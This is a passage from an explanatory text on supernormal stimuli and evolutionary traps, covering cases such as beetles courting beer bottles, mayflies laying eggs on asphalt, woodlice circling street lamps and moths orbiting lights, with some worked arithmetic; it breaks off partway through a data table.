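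This may explain why the gull data differ for egg size and background colour. A bigger egg covers more of the retina, so size probably acts more like intensity, and the preference could extend far beyond natural sizes. Background colour would act more like wavelength, with the preference peaking somewhere near the natural colours.

A weakness in comparing learned and inherited preferences is that Hanson chose his unrewarded stimulus, but nobody knows for certain which stimulus had that role in the evolution of an egg preference. Ringed plovers lay light brown eggs with dark brown speckles, and in a 1937 experiment they preferred white dummies with black speckles. Ghirlanda and Enquist propose that the plover's negative stimulus is the brown-grey sand around the nest, so plovers should prefer eggs that contrast with the sand more than their own do. They call this provisional because the experimenters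 tried no other dummies. Further tests could prove it wrong, since the model also predicts that plovers will choose a normal egg over a plain sand-coloured one, and the plain one over a dark egg with light speckles.

The model also has limits. Pigeons trained to peck at a line of a certain tilt respond less the further the line is rotated from that tilt. Simple receptor overlap cannot produce this gradient, because lines at different tilts overlap only near their centre. The model does not fully account for blocking either, in which animals that already know that a light signals food learn less about a tone presented with the light.

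### Hidden preferences in artificial networks

Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak (1993) had already used a simpler kind of model, artificial neural networks, to simulate how female birds recognise males. These networks model perception with connected units. According to India Environment Portal's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female*, the network's input represented a male with a certain tail length, and the strength of its output represented the female's response. A procedure modelled on natural selection then shaped the networks. The simulations suggested that recognition systems have "hidden preferences" for signals they have never encountered, which could start the evolution of extravagant ornaments.

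Hidden preferences arise easily even in a very simple network. Suppose the network has to respond to males with 10-centimetre tails and ignore birds with 5-centimetre tails. It can do this by subtracting 7.5 from the tail length, which gives 2.5 for the males and −2.5 for the other birds. A male with a 15-centimetre tail then scores 7.5, three times as much as a male with a 10-centimetre tail, even though no male with such a long tail was present during selection.

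This example also shows the network's weakness. With one input and no other working parts, its response has to keep rising. Critics argued in 1995 that very simple networks may differ from real recognition systems in important ways, and that their responses to exaggerated signals may not closely match peak shift or supernormal responses in animals. They similarly objected that some networks' preference for symmetrical patterns could result from the particular way researchers had set up the models. They viewed more sophisticated networks, which reproduce known properties of visual systems, more favorably. Ghirlanda and Enquist later used input units that behaved like receptors, and reported that even simple networks then reproduced detailed findings on generalization. This partly answers the critics for ordinary gradients, but it doesn't show that hidden preferences drove the evolution of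 any particular ornament.

Fuller (2009), in *A Test of the Critical Assumption of the Sensory Bias Model*, used networks to examine the related idea that selection for one preference also produces another. A fish that evolved to look for orange food might come to prefer orange mates. When Fuller selected for foraging and mating preferences together, the two evolved independently. When she selected only for foraging preferences, mating preferences shifted in the same direction, but only slightly and inconsistently. So even in a network, a preference that starts as a side effect need not persist once selection acts on it directly.

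### What cuckoos get from their hosts

Staddon's argument assumes that the exaggerated object does not occur in nature. A parasite that could produce it would benefit, so parasites are a good place to look for preferences that can be exploited this way. The common cuckoo lays its eggs in other birds' nests, and the chick grows up alone, fed by foster parents much smaller than itself. The chick's wide red gape was long the favourite candidate for a supernormal stimulus.

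Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999), in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo (Cuculus canorus)*, tested whether redness alone attracts extra feeding by reddening the mouths of nestling robins, dunnocks and reed warblers, three of the cuckoo's main hosts. The parents gave these chicks no more food than the untreated ones. The experiment did not test the size of the gape.

Rebecca Kilner, David Noble and Nick Davies (1999) found that a cuckoo chick uses its begging calls to make up for having only one mouth to show, where a brood has several. Reed warbler parents decide how much food to bring based on both the open mouths they see and the begging calls they hear. In playback experiments, parents feeding their own brood brought more food when they also heard the calls of a cuckoo or of a whole brood of reed warblers, but not when they heard those of one extra reed warbler chick. Sridhar (2017)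 explains in *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999*, introducing an interview with Kilner, that the cuckoo's mouth and calls together get it as much care as the warblers would give a brood of their own.

Suppose warbler parents feed their nest at a rate equal to the sum of two scores, one for visible mouths and one for calls. If a normal brood of four chicks scores 4 on each (the numbers are invented), the total is 8. A lone cuckoo chick whose mouth scores 2 then needs a calling score of 6 to be fed at the same rate as the brood, which is far more calling than one warbler chick would produce.

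The cuckoo exploits the proxy its hosts use to judge what their young need, but it gets an ordinary amount of care. The result supports the general idea that parasites exploit such proxies. It is weaker evidence for a preference that keeps rising beyond the natural range, because a cuckoo could get this much care even if the warblers' response stopped rising at the level of a full brood.

Brown-headed cowbirds, which also leave their young to foster parents, don't fit the idea of an irresistible chick very well either. Dearborn (1998) studied them in the nests of indigo buntings and found no support for the idea that novel begging behaviour helps them get food. His results did suggest that bunting chicks in nests without a cowbird could get more food by exaggerating their own begging. Dearborn mentions the risk of attracting nest predators as a possible reason they don't. This complicates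 Staddon's argument when the stimulus is a signal, because extreme versions may be missing from nature if they harm the sender.

### When a good rule stops paying

Suppose an animal meets objects that all carry the same cue, like a turtle that cannot tell jellyfish from plastic bags. Let *p* be the chance that an object with the cue is genuine, *b* the gain from accepting a genuine object and *c* the cost of accepting a false one. Refusing gains and costs nothing. Accepting earns, on average,

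*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

This is above zero when *p*(*b* + *c*) > *c*, so accepting pays as long as *p* is above the threshold

*p*\* = *c*/(*b* + *c*).

With *b* = 10 and *c* = 1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. If 80% of the objects are genuine, an animal that always accepts earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8 per encounter. If the share of genuine objects falls to 5% and the animal still accepts every object, it loses 0.45 per encounter.

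Under this threshold, an animal that makes frequent mistakes is not necessarily in a trap. In this example, nine out of ten objects could be false and accepting them all would still gain the animal 0.1 units per encounter. Accepting can also become harmful when few objects are false, if each false one does enough damage. If a false object does 90 units of harm because it can block the gut, the threshold rises to 0.9, and accepting loses an average of 10 units per encounter even when 80% of the objects are real food.

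The same arithmetic applies to defences against danger, where *b* is the loss that a response prevents and *c* is the loss from a false alarm. If fleeing loses an animal 1 unit but prevents a loss of 1,000 when a predator is present, the animal should flee whenever the chance of a predator is above about one in a thousand. Nesse (2018) uses this reasoning in *The smoke detector principle* to explain why anxiety, pain and vomiting so often occur when they are not needed. An animal that runs from harmless tourists may therefore be following a sound rule, as long as running does it little harm and predators are still around.

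Real cues also vary in strength, which gives the animal more than a choice between accepting everything and refusing everything. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* separates two things that selection can change in such cases. Bias is how readily an animal responds to a cue of a given strength, and discrimination is how well it can tell the two kinds of object apart. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for decisions like these, gives the best bias for a given level of discrimination. If a share *q* of all objects is genuine, the animal should accept an object when

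(how likely a genuine object is to look like this) ÷ (how likely a false one is) > (1 − *q*)*c*/(*qb*).

With *b* = 10 and *c* = 1 as before, the right-hand side is 0.025 when 80% of objects are genuine, so the animal should accept almost anything. When only 5% are genuine, it is 1.9, so the animal should accept an object only if it looks nearly twice as typical of the genuine kind as of the false kind. If cue strength follows a bell curve centred on 1 for genuine objects and on 0 for false ones, each with a standard deviation of 1, the animal in this second case should accept only cues stronger than about 1.14. Without any improvement in eyesight, it then gains about 0.10 per encounter on average, whereas accepting everything would lose 0.45.

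Becoming choosier, the usual remedy, can backfire, though, when the false objects have the stronger cue. If their curve is centred on 2, the animal should accept only cues *weaker* than about 0.86. Demanding a stronger cue would make it reject the genuine objects first and keep more of the false ones. The two failures therefore occur together when a fake is exaggerated.

A better remedy is to check a second cue that the fakes lack. *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution* discusses the philosopher Kim Sterelny's distinction between animals that rely on one signal and animals that use several. A cockroach escapes a toad by detecting the gust of air from the toad's strike, which works well because the gust reliably indicates a toad. Reed warblers decide whether to accept an egg based on its size, when it appeared and whether they have seen a cuckoo, because no single cue is good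 enough.

Egg rejection is also the closest thing to a natural test of the threshold. Suppose a warbler has four eggs, one of which looks odd. If the odd egg is her own, keeping it saves one chick, so *b* = 1. If it is a cuckoo's, keeping it means she loses the other three, so *c* = 3. She should therefore keep the egg if the probability that it is hers is above the threshold of 3/4. Where cuckoos are rare, most odd eggs will be the bird's own, and hosts that accept them will sometimes raise a cuckoo without having made a bad decision.

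Biologists have debated two explanations for why hosts accept cuckoo eggs, which Davies (1999) discusses in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*. Under evolutionary lag, rejecting the eggs would benefit hosts, but the behavior has not yet spread. Under equilibrium, accepting them is still the better policy because rejection carries its own risks. Experiments support the prediction that hosts become less accepting when false eggs turn up, since Davies reports that egg rejection evolved in response to parasitism. But finding a warbler with a cuckoo in its nest does not settle which explanation applies. The host's rule is out of date only under lag, and to show that, researchers need to know how often odd eggs are the host's own and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

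## Beetles on bottles, mayflies on asphalt and the proof that a trap exists

The jewel beetle that tries to mate with beer bottles is one of the best-known examples of an evolutionary trap, and the original report of it is two pages long. In September 1981 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz were near Dongara, Western Australia, where male jewel beetles were flying a metre or two above the ground in search of females, which are larger and cannot fly. Accounts differ on how many beetles the two men first saw on bottles. Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* describes two males landing on a stubbie, a squat 375-millilitre beer bottle, and trying to mate with it, then two more males, each on its own bottle. KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), which quotes Gwynne and Rentz's paper, describes one male on the first bottle and one on each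 of two others.

Gwynne and Rentz then set four stubbies side by side on open ground, where passing males could see them. Within half an hour, beetles had come to two of them. Six males mounted bottles during the trial, and each stayed until the entomologists removed it. They also saw one male hold on to a bottle while ants bit its exposed genitals. The beer did not attract the males, since the bottles had long been dry and the males did not gather at the neck.

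Gwynne and Rentz (1983) suggested in the abstract of *Beetles on the Bottle* that the males responded to the colour of the glass and to light reflected from small bumps on its surface. Like the glass, a female's wing cases are brown and textured. Size may matter too. According to Lochman Transparencies' *Jewel Beetle*, males in species with much larger females tend to prefer the biggest ones, and a stubbie is bigger than any female.

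The trial could not separate these cues, because it used only stubbies. An experimenter using Tinbergen's method with gull chicks would have set out smooth brown bottles, bumpy clear ones and small brown ones, and counted the males on each. The caption to a photograph of four males on one bottle at Shark Bay, published with Van Den Berg (2021), *This beetle's misplaced affection has deadly consequences*, refers to the species' apparent "supernormal" drive to mate with a beer bottle. But the trial did not offer a female next to a bottle, so six males on bottles do not show that the bottle is a supernormal stimulus, which a male would pass over a female to reach.

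In 2016, male beetles in Western Australia were reported to be pursuing fluorescent orange objects, apparently including safety vests and vehicle indicators, and rangers planned a study to find out which feature attracted them. Brown is a dark orange, so a male that responds to hue and ignores brightness might treat a vest and a bottle alike. This remains a guess until someone varies colour and shine separately. Newer stubbies are mostly darker and lack the bumps near the base, and the Swan Brewery is rumoured to have changed them to spare the beetles. Setting out old and new bottles together would be a simple way to test the original suggestion.

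The beetle's name is uncertain. Gwynne and Rentz called it *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, and the Australian Faunal Directory lists their paper under *Julodimorpha bakewellii*. The picture library Lochman Transparencies and the 2016 reports use *Julodimorpha saundersii*, which the library describes as found only in Western Australia. Australian Geographic keeps the older name and says the beetle lives in dry country all over Australia. The difference in range matters for conservation because a species confined to one state has fewer places to escape a local danger.

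### Do bottles threaten the beetle?

Gwynne and Rentz's half-hour trial with six males cannot support the claim in *The Giant Jewel Beetle That Mates With Beer Bottles* that the habit seriously threatens the species' survival. Because they removed the males, the trial does not even show how long each would have stayed, or whether any would have died there.

When males waste time on bottles, the number of young falls only if some females go unmated as a result. Suppose that males come upon each female at random, on average *m* times while she is ready to mate. The chance that no male finds her is then *e*^(−*m*). To use invented values, if *m* is 6 and bottles keep half the males occupied, *m* falls to 3 and the share of unmated females rises from about 0.2% to 5%. In a sparse population where *m* is only 1, the same loss of males raises the share from 37% to 61%. The same litter could therefore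 do much more harm to a sparse population than to a dense one, so a claim about the species' survival needs at least a count of males on bottles, an estimate of the total number of males, and the share of females that lay fertile eggs.

### What a proven trap requires

In 2006, Robertson and Hutto set out three things researchers must show to call a habitat an ecological trap. First, animals must prefer one habitat to another, or choose both equally readily. Second, some reasonable measure of survival or reproduction must differ between the habitats. Third, the animals must do worse in the habitat they prefer, or in one they choose as readily as a better one.

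In symbols, let *P* be the chance that an animal chooses an option when both are available, and *W* its later survival or reproduction there. A severe trap requires

*P*(bad) > *P*(good) and *W*(bad) < *W*(good),

and an equal-preference trap requires *P*(bad) = *P*(good) with the same inequality in *W*. The conditions were written for habitats but carry over to mates and food. For the beetle, the options would be a bottle and a female within sight of the same male, and Gwynne and Rentz measured neither *P* nor *W*.

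Preference is the harder of the two to measure. Robertson and Hutto reject the assumption, common among field biologists, that the habitat with more animals is the preferred one. If ten dominant males hold a whole wood and drive thirty weaker ones into a patch of scrub of the same size, the scrub has three times as many birds, though all of them would rather be in the wood.

Robertson and Hutto recommend combining several kinds of evidence about which habitat animals prefer, because each kind can mislead. Migrants choose afresh each spring, so the habitat that fills first is probably the one they like best. Dominant animals should hold a larger share of a preferred habitat, and its occupants should return to it more faithfully. Numbers should also vary less from year to year there, since the overflow from good years ends up elsewhere. But if older birds migrate earlier than younger ones and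 have different tastes, arrival dates will not show what the population as a whole prefers. An experimenter can offer the options directly, but a laboratory may leave out cues or competitors that affect the choice in the wild.

As a shortcut, researchers often put artificial nests in different habitats and count how many nests predators raid. At best, this estimates the danger in each habitat. It can't show that a trap exists, because no bird chose the nest sites and the danger can't be compared with a preference.

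Robertson and Hutto also warn against judging a choice by one bad season. The safest nest sites can change from year to year, and a site where chicks die this summer may still be the best on average over a bird's lifetime. A new habitat might also harm the young while helping the adults survive. Studies seldom follow the whole life cycle, so Robertson and Hutto ask for proof that animals do worse in at least one part of it.

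### How mayflies mistake a road for water

Mayflies spend most of their lives in water as nymphs, then emerge as short-lived winged adults that mate in swarms. The females must then find water again to lay their eggs, and they recognize it by the polarization of reflected light, a property that human eyes barely notice. In direct sunlight, the electric field of the light vibrates in every direction perpendicular to its path, but in light reflected off a smooth, level surface, it vibrates mostly horizontally. In nature, a large surface that reflects light this way is usually water.

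György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics had watched mayflies mate above dry roads near Hungarian streams and lay their eggs on the asphalt. Existing explanations did not account for eggs on a dry road. Biologists had assumed that a road served the swarm as a landmark, and that only wet roads, being shiny, fooled females into laying. *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) describes the experiments they ran to find the cue, on a road beside a mountain creek about 30 kilometres from Budapest in the springs of 1996 and 1997. They laid 1-by-2-metre sheets of different materials half a metre apart on the asphalt and counted the mayflies that landed on a small square of each in 30 seconds. They changed the order of the sheets at random so that no material kept the best position.

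On the evening of 23 May 1996, fourteen such counts of *Rhithrogena semicolorata* added up to 530 landings on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminium foil. On 3 June, eight counts of a larger species, *Epeorus silvicola*, gave 117, 2 and 0 landings on the same three surfaces, in the same order. One insect could land many times, but the differences are too large for that to matter much.

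The sheets differed in brightness as well as polarization, which the team measured with a video camera:

| Surface | Brightness compared with foil | Degree of polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23% | 55% |
| Wet asphalt | 39% | 51% |
| Dry asphalt | 26% | 31% |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | 18% | 15% |
| Matt black cloth | 24% | 9% |
| Shiny white plastic | 98% | 8% |
| Matt white cloth | 100% | 3% |
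| Aluminium foil | 100% | 3% |

Brightness alone doesn't explain where the mayflies landed. The foil and white sheets were the brightest surfaces but did not attract the most mayflies. Black plastic and matt black cloth were almost equally dark, yet on 11 May 1997 the plastic drew 651 landings and the cloth 29. A slightly shiny black cloth did better relative to the plastic in an earlier test, with 38 landings to the plastic's 217. From these results, Kriska and colleagues estimated that the lowest degree of polarization that attracts mayflies is between 9% and 15%.

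Several further checks support the idea that polarized light attracted the mayflies. When the team held the black plastic upright, so that its reflected light no longer vibrated horizontally, mayflies did not swarm at it. Smell is an unlikely cue because the black and white plastic were the same material. Warmth could not explain the choice because the sheets were all the same temperature. The warm road did, however, prolong swarming by about 15 minutes compared with the creek. When the team netted mayflies over the black plastic and released them on different sheets, they flew back to the plastic. Mayflies released on a second black sheet carried on mating and laying, so the netting had not driven the others away. After swarming, mayflies roosted equally on all the materials, which shows that the plastic attracted them only while they were looking for a place to breed.

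The harm is easier to establish than the preference. A female mayfly carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs in a packet. Eggs laid on asphalt cannot survive, so researchers don't need a season of data to compare *W* on the road with *W* in the creek.

Kriska and colleagues compared the light reflected by roads and a creek, and inferred that roads can attract mayflies more than the creek does. A smooth road reflects a uniform, horizontally polarized signal. Ripples break up the reflection from a creek, trees shade it, and light that comes back up from below the surface vibrates vertically, which partly cancels the horizontal signal. Robertson and Hutto rate this study among the strongest demonstrations of a severe trap, with asphalt as a supernormal stimulus. The evidence about the light is good, but the experiments do not quite show that asphalt is a supernormal stimulus, because the sheets all lay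 on the road and none of them was water. Only a choice between road and water could show which of them mayflies prefer.

The polarization of light reflected from dry asphalt is sometimes within the natural range. *Disentangling the visual cues of an evolutionary trap for aquatic insects* (Forgan, Cohen Suárez and colleagues, 2026) gives the range for natural water as roughly 30% to 80%, and the dry asphalt in the table is at the bottom of it. The team measured at 70 degrees from the vertical. The figure would be higher at about 57 degrees, where asphalt polarizes light almost completely. Wherever light from the asphalt is more polarized than light from the creek, the mayflies' preference for stronger polarization would draw them to the road. Forgan and colleagues suggest that this preference evolved because stronger polarization in nature can indicate deeper, calmer water or a dark bottom,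 so females that preferred it may have laid their eggs in better places.

The road is a trap even if mayflies merely fail to tell it from the creek, which in some places was only a metre away. Field observations at bridges are consistent with this. Egri, Pereszlényi and colleagues (2017), in *How can Asphalt Roads Extend the Range of In Situ Polarized Light*, describe how females of *Ephemera danica* swarm above a creek and then fly upstream, and how a bridge can divert them away from the water and along the road that crosses it. The share of a population's eggs that ends up on asphalt remains unknown. If it is one in a hundred, the trap harms the females that fall into it but has a barely noticeable effect on the creek's population.

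Experiments on dragonflies provide the comparison with water that the road experiment lacks. After the Gulf War left lakes of crude oil in the Kuwaiti desert, dragonflies tried to lay eggs in them and died in the oil. Horváth and colleagues later ran choice experiments in which dragonflies found crude oil more attractive than water. Polarization may not be their only guide, since dragonflies and damselflies can also assess other features of water. According to *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*, the importance of those features relative to polarization remains unclear.

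### White lines on black panels

If polarization attracts the insects, breaking up the polarized surface should attract fewer of them. Horváth, Robertson and others tested this on solar panels in 2010. Mayflies, stoneflies and two groups of flies went to dark panels as they would to water, and white borders and grids cut their numbers by a factor of 10 to 26. Because the grid covers part of the panel, it reduces performance, by about 1.8% according to Enviweb. The experiment measured attraction, not eggs lost or insects eaten, so it is better evidence that the grids work than that panels harm insect populations.

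A less reflective surface is another possible remedy. In *Polarized light pollution of matte solar panels*, Száz, Mihályi and colleagues (2016) found that anti-reflective panels produce less polarized light but help only some aquatic insects.

Forgan and colleagues asked why white lines deter insects. Insects might judge a surface by how much of it polarizes light, or they might avoid a surface that lines have divided into small patches. The researchers painted trays black, added white lines that covered 2.2%, 6.5% or 11% of the surface, and filled the trays with oil to trap whatever landed. For each coverage, one tray had lines that crossed and divided the black area into separate pieces, and another had lines that left it undivided. A seventh tray had no lines. The trays stood beside the Shenandoah River in Virginia for 60 to 90 minutes on six evenings in the summer of 2023.

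They caught 810 flies, of which 531 were long-legged flies (Dolichopodidae), but too few mayflies or caddisflies to analyse. White lines covering only 2.2% of the tray cut the catch of long-legged flies by 57.6% compared with the plain black tray. Dividing the black area had no detectable effect on the catch of long-legged flies. For other aquatic flies, it lowered the catch when 2.2% of the tray was white, raised it at 6.5% and had no clear effect at 11%.

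Forgan and colleagues conclude that long-legged flies probably average over the whole surface, but their data leave room for doubt. Landings fell by more than half on a tray that was still 97.8% black, so flies that averaged would have had to respond very strongly to a small change. Among the trays with lines, the amount of white had no statistically significant effect. The flies may instead have reacted to the mere presence of white lines, in which case panel makers would need only a few thin ones.

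Forgan and colleagues point out that no one has yet tested whether solar panels trap insects in the landscapes where the panels stand, and that many panels already have non-polarizing grid lines for engineering reasons. The panels on a given roof may therefore attract fewer insects than the black test surfaces did. Showing that panels are a trap would require counts of the eggs laid on the glass and in the nearest pond at real solar farms near water.

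### Five cases out of forty-five

Robertson and Hutto applied their criteria to 45 papers published up to 2005 that had been presented, or later cited, as having found an ecological trap. Only eight had a reasonable measure of preference. Eighteen relied on the density of nests, territories or animals. Six compared the habitat that animals used with what was available, which shows where the animals ended up but not what they would have chosen. Measures of harm were more common but usually partial. Twenty-seven papers had estimates of reproduction alone, six of survival alone, and one of both.

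Five papers met all the criteria. Robertson and Hutto called the evidence strong if the study had several plots or trials of each kind, and weak if it had only one.

| Animal | Evidence of preference | Harm | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayflies on asphalt | Choice experiments | Eggs die | Strong |
| Dragonflies on oil | Choice experiments | Adults die | Strong |
| Indigo buntings at cut forest edges | Older males settle there and return more faithfully | Fewer young | Strong |
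| Blackcaps in a plantation of foreign trees | Males arrive there first | More nests fail | Weak |
| Chestnut-collared longspurs in foreign grassland | Arrival dates equal in both habitats | More nests fail, chicks grow more slowly | Weak |

The bunting study shows how much work it takes to prove that a trap exists. Weldon and Haddad cut forest clearings in different shapes, some with much more edge than others. The clearings with more edge attracted older males, which returned to them more reliably from year to year, but birds that nested nearer to edges raised fewer young, presumably because predators hunt there. To show this, the researchers had to create the habitats, follow individual birds across years and record their nests. Most of the other 40 papers included at least one of these steps, but not all three.

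Some papers failed the test even though nobody disputes the harm they describe. Young seabirds fly toward bright lights, often collide with them and die, but the paper on them did not measure preference. Other papers failed because they found no harm. Goldeneye ducks, for example, preferred nest sites close to the shore and the forest edge but suffered no detectable loss there. Robertson and Hutto stress that many of these studies had other aims, so failing the test does not make them poor studies. They conclude that traps are rare, hard to detect, or both.

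We cannot tell from the five successes which it is, because biologists do not pick their cases at random. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 altered habitats are traps, and that conspicuous heaps of dead animals or ruined eggs appear in half of the traps and in 1% of the other habitats. Researchers who go where the heaps are will visit 25 traps and about 10 habitats that are not traps. More than 70% of the places they study will be traps, although only 5% of all altered habitats are. They will also miss the other 25 traps, where the harm may be less visible, such as birds raising 2.1 chicks when they could have raised 2.6. These numbers are made up, but two of the three strong cases do involve insects that visibly die on oil or lay masses of doomed eggs in the open.

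Fame is an even poorer guide to whether a trap has been proven. The beetle paper won an Ig Nobel Prize, an award for research that makes people laugh and then think, as reported in Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize WINNER*. But its four-bottle trial does not meet the standard of proof that the longspur case barely met.

Evidence has accumulated since 2006, and research has spread beyond habitat to other kinds of traps, which Robertson, Rehage and Sih discuss in *Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps* (2013). In 2019, Robertson and Blumstein counted 100 species caught in evolutionary traps of any kind. That figure can't be compared directly with the earlier count of five papers, which covered only ecological traps. Robertson and Blumstein also report that traps commonly affect threatened species. This may be partly because conservation biologists watch threatened species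 more closely than common ones.

Proving that a trap exists does not prove that the population is declining. Robertson and Hutto define a trap by what individual animals choose and how they fare. Hale and Swearer (2016) explain in *Ecological traps* that others reserve the word for preferred habitats so poor that the whole population shrinks. Hale and Swearer consider this larger scale more useful for managers, but found that most field research covers a few patches of habitat close together. Such research cannot show whether animals from better habitat elsewhere make up the losses. If a trap is small compared with the good habitat around it, the population may hardly suffer, and selection against the animals' preference will be weak, so the trap can last a long time.

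### Woodlice under street lamps

Strange behaviour can quickly come to be called a trap, as a discovery reported in 2026 shows. Amateur naturalists in northern Israel filmed thousands of woodlice walking in circles on summer nights. Sheizaf, Itzkovich and Chipman (2026), in *A Novel Light‐Induced Collective Circular Movement in Armadillo sordidus Isopods*, analysed five videos taken at two places between 2021 and 2025. Four showed woodlice circling an empty centre, and the fifth showed a crowd moving in all directions. The circles always formed near working street lamps.

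The team looked for the cause at one of the sites. A strong magnet half a metre from a circle had no visible effect, which counts against the idea that magnetic irregularities in the local rock confuse the animals. Ultraviolet light drew some woodlice but produced no circles. Woodlice also gathered close to a white lamp that shone along the ground, but they did not circle. When the team mounted the same lamp on a tripod and pointed it at the ground, woodlice streamed toward it and began to circle beneath it in all three trials. One video frame showed about 5,575 of them, and the team thinks the true number was at least three times as high. They propose that an overhead lamp lights a round patch of ground, and that woodlice follow the edge of the patch once there are enough of them.

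The trials are good evidence that a lamp can set off the circling, but weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the team ran them on nights when the woodlice had already gathered and were circling nearby. People with phone cameras are also unlikely to notice woodlice in the dark, so the fact that every sighting was near a lamp is weaker evidence than it seems.

The Hebrew University of Jerusalem's press release about the study, *Streetlights Trap Isopods in Mysterious "Death Spirals"*, named the circles after a behavior of army ants, which can follow one another in a ring until they die if they lose their way. Sheizaf and colleagues mention a superficial resemblance, but they did not observe a death spiral. They describe their woodlice as healthy and active, and the only sign of harm was a centipede that appeared to be eating some of them. BGR's *Streetlights Could Be Unexpectedly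 Trapping Bugs In A Dangerous Cycle* also presented the animals as trapped.

The woodlice evidence comes closer to meeting Robertson and Hutto's standard for preference than for harm. The animals left dark ground for lit ground in every trial with a white lamp overhead, though the team did not follow individuals to see how many stayed behind. Harm is plausible, but no one has measured it yet. Woodlice dry out easily and normally shelter by day and forage at night, so a night of walking in circles could deprive them of water and food. Of 102 animals the team collected from one circle, 82 were female and 24 of those were carrying young, so any harm could reach the next generation.

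It is also unclear what a patch of white light would have led a woodlouse to before there were lamps, whereas horizontally polarized light once led mayflies to water. The circling could therefore be a side effect of how woodlice steer, with no formerly reliable cue behind it. To test for harm, researchers could light some patches of ground and leave others dark, mark woodlice in both, and compare how many survive the summer and how many young they leave.

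## Tracking moths around lamps

Moths circling a street lamp look as though they are trying to reach it. The best-known explanation, which is over 100 years old according to Northern Woodlands' *Moths Fatal Attraction*, is that they mistake the lamp for the moon. A moth can fly straight by keeping the moon at a constant angle to its path, because the moon is so far away that its direction hardly changes as the moth moves. The direction of a lamp a few metres away changes quickly, so the moth has to keep turning to hold it at a constant angle.

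To find the path it will follow, let *r* be the moth's distance from the lamp and *α* the angle between its heading and the direction of the lamp. At speed *v*, the moth approaches the lamp at *v* cos *α* and moves around it at *v* sin *α*. While it travels a small angle d*θ* around the lamp, its distance changes by

d*r* = −*r* cot *α* d*θ*,

which gives

*r* = *r*₀·exp(−*θ* cot *α*),

where *r*₀ is the starting distance and *θ* is in radians. This curve is a logarithmic spiral. Hooper Museum's *The Evolution of Flight* illustrates it with a moth that holds a candle at 80 degrees. The cotangent of 80 degrees is about 0.176, so one full circuit multiplies the distance by exp(−1.11), or about a third. A moth that starts 9 metres away will be about 3 metres away after one circuit and 1 metre away after two. The spiral leads outward at angles above 90 degrees, and the moth flies in a circle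 only at exactly 90.

If moths steered by the moon and mistook lamps for it, lasting orbits should be rare. Moths travelling in different directions would hold the light at different angles, and only a 90-degree angle would keep them at a constant distance from the lamp. At 45 degrees, half a circuit would bring a moth 96% closer to the lamp, and even at 89 degrees, each full circuit would bring it about 10% closer. The World (2024) notes that the hypothesis predicts many inward spirals ending in collisions, which usually don't match the orbits people see. A moth using the lamp as a compass should also keep it on the same side of its body, and would have no reason to turn upside down.

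Biologists had also suggested that insects might fly toward a lamp as they would toward a gap in the foliage, that its heat might attract them, or that its glare might blind them and make their flight erratic. Choosing between these ideas required three-dimensional records of flight. These were hard to make in dim light, so some earlier researchers had attached moths to polystyrene boats.

### Keeping the back to the sky

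A flying insect needs to know which way is up, but it can't easily separate the pull of gravity from its own acceleration. Most of the senses it uses for balance measure how fast it is rotating, not its orientation. Small insects also can't glide, so they can't rely on their shape to keep them stable. Throughout the history of insect flight, the sky has been brighter than the ground, even at night. Most flying insects use this difference through the dorsal light response, a reflex that turns an animal's back toward the brightest part of its surroundings. Earlier researchers had demonstrated the reflex in tethered insects.

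*Why flying insects gather at artificial light* (Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the same reflex traps insects near lamps. An insect's wings push it in a roughly fixed direction relative to its body, upward and slightly forward, so it steers by tilting. If a lamp is to one side, the insect banks toward it and circles it. If the lamp is behind, the insect tilts upward and climbs until it stalls. If the lamp is below, the insect turns upside down and its wings push it toward the ground.

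A simplified calculation shows how this could produce a steady orbit. Suppose an insect flies in a level circle of radius *r*, at a height *h* below the lamp, with its back pointing straight at it. Its wings then push it toward the lamp, much as a string pulls on a ball swinging in a circle below a hook. The vertical part of the push has to support the insect's weight, and the horizontal part has to bend its path, so

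*r*/*h* = *v*²/(*gr*), and therefore *r* = *v*√(*h*/*g*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 2 metres a second and half a metre below the lamp, the radius is about 45 centimetres. The calculation ignores drag, but it shows that an insect could orbit without happening to hold the lamp at exactly 90 degrees.

### What the cameras recorded

Fabian and colleagues filmed wild insects at Monteverde in Costa Rica in 2022 and 2023. They used a pair of synchronised high-speed cameras, usually at 500 frames a second, and infrared light that did not seem to affect the insects. The cameras covered a space about 2 metres across, and half of the 477 videos lasted less than 1.7 seconds. The team noted whether any insect in each video was orbiting, stalling or inverting:

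| Lighting | Videos | Orbiting | Stalling | Inverting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lamp | 41 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Bulb facing down | 125 | 96 | 82 | 83 |
| Vertical tube | 127 | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| Bulb facing up | 83 | 16 | 38 | 44 |
| Lit sheet on the ground | 46 | 0 | 1 | 42 |
| Lit sheet overhead | 55 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

Orbiting was common around hanging lamps and much rarer around a bulb that faced up from a tripod. This fits the calculation above, which works only for an insect below the lamp. The team describes its classification as somewhat subjective. The videos covered ten orders of insects, but most showed moths or butterflies. Larger insects were easier to track, and those tracked averaged 29 millimetres long, although most insects visible at the lamps were under a centimetre.

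To measure tilt precisely, the team glued a small frame with three reflective markers to each insect's back and recorded its flight in a tent 2 metres wide. The main tests used yellow underwing moths, atlas moths and two species of dragonfly. Dragonflies fly by day and don't usually gather at lamps, so they helped show how general the reflex is. In 538 recorded tracks, all four kinds of insect flew mostly at right angles to the direction of the lamp.

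The table below gives the typical sideways tilt, or bank, of each kind of insect. A tilt index of 1 would mean the back always leaned directly toward the lamp, and −1 that it always leaned directly away.

| Insect | Median bank under a lit ceiling | Median bank near a lamp | Tilt index near a lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common darter dragonfly | 11.9° | 43.8° | 0.84 |
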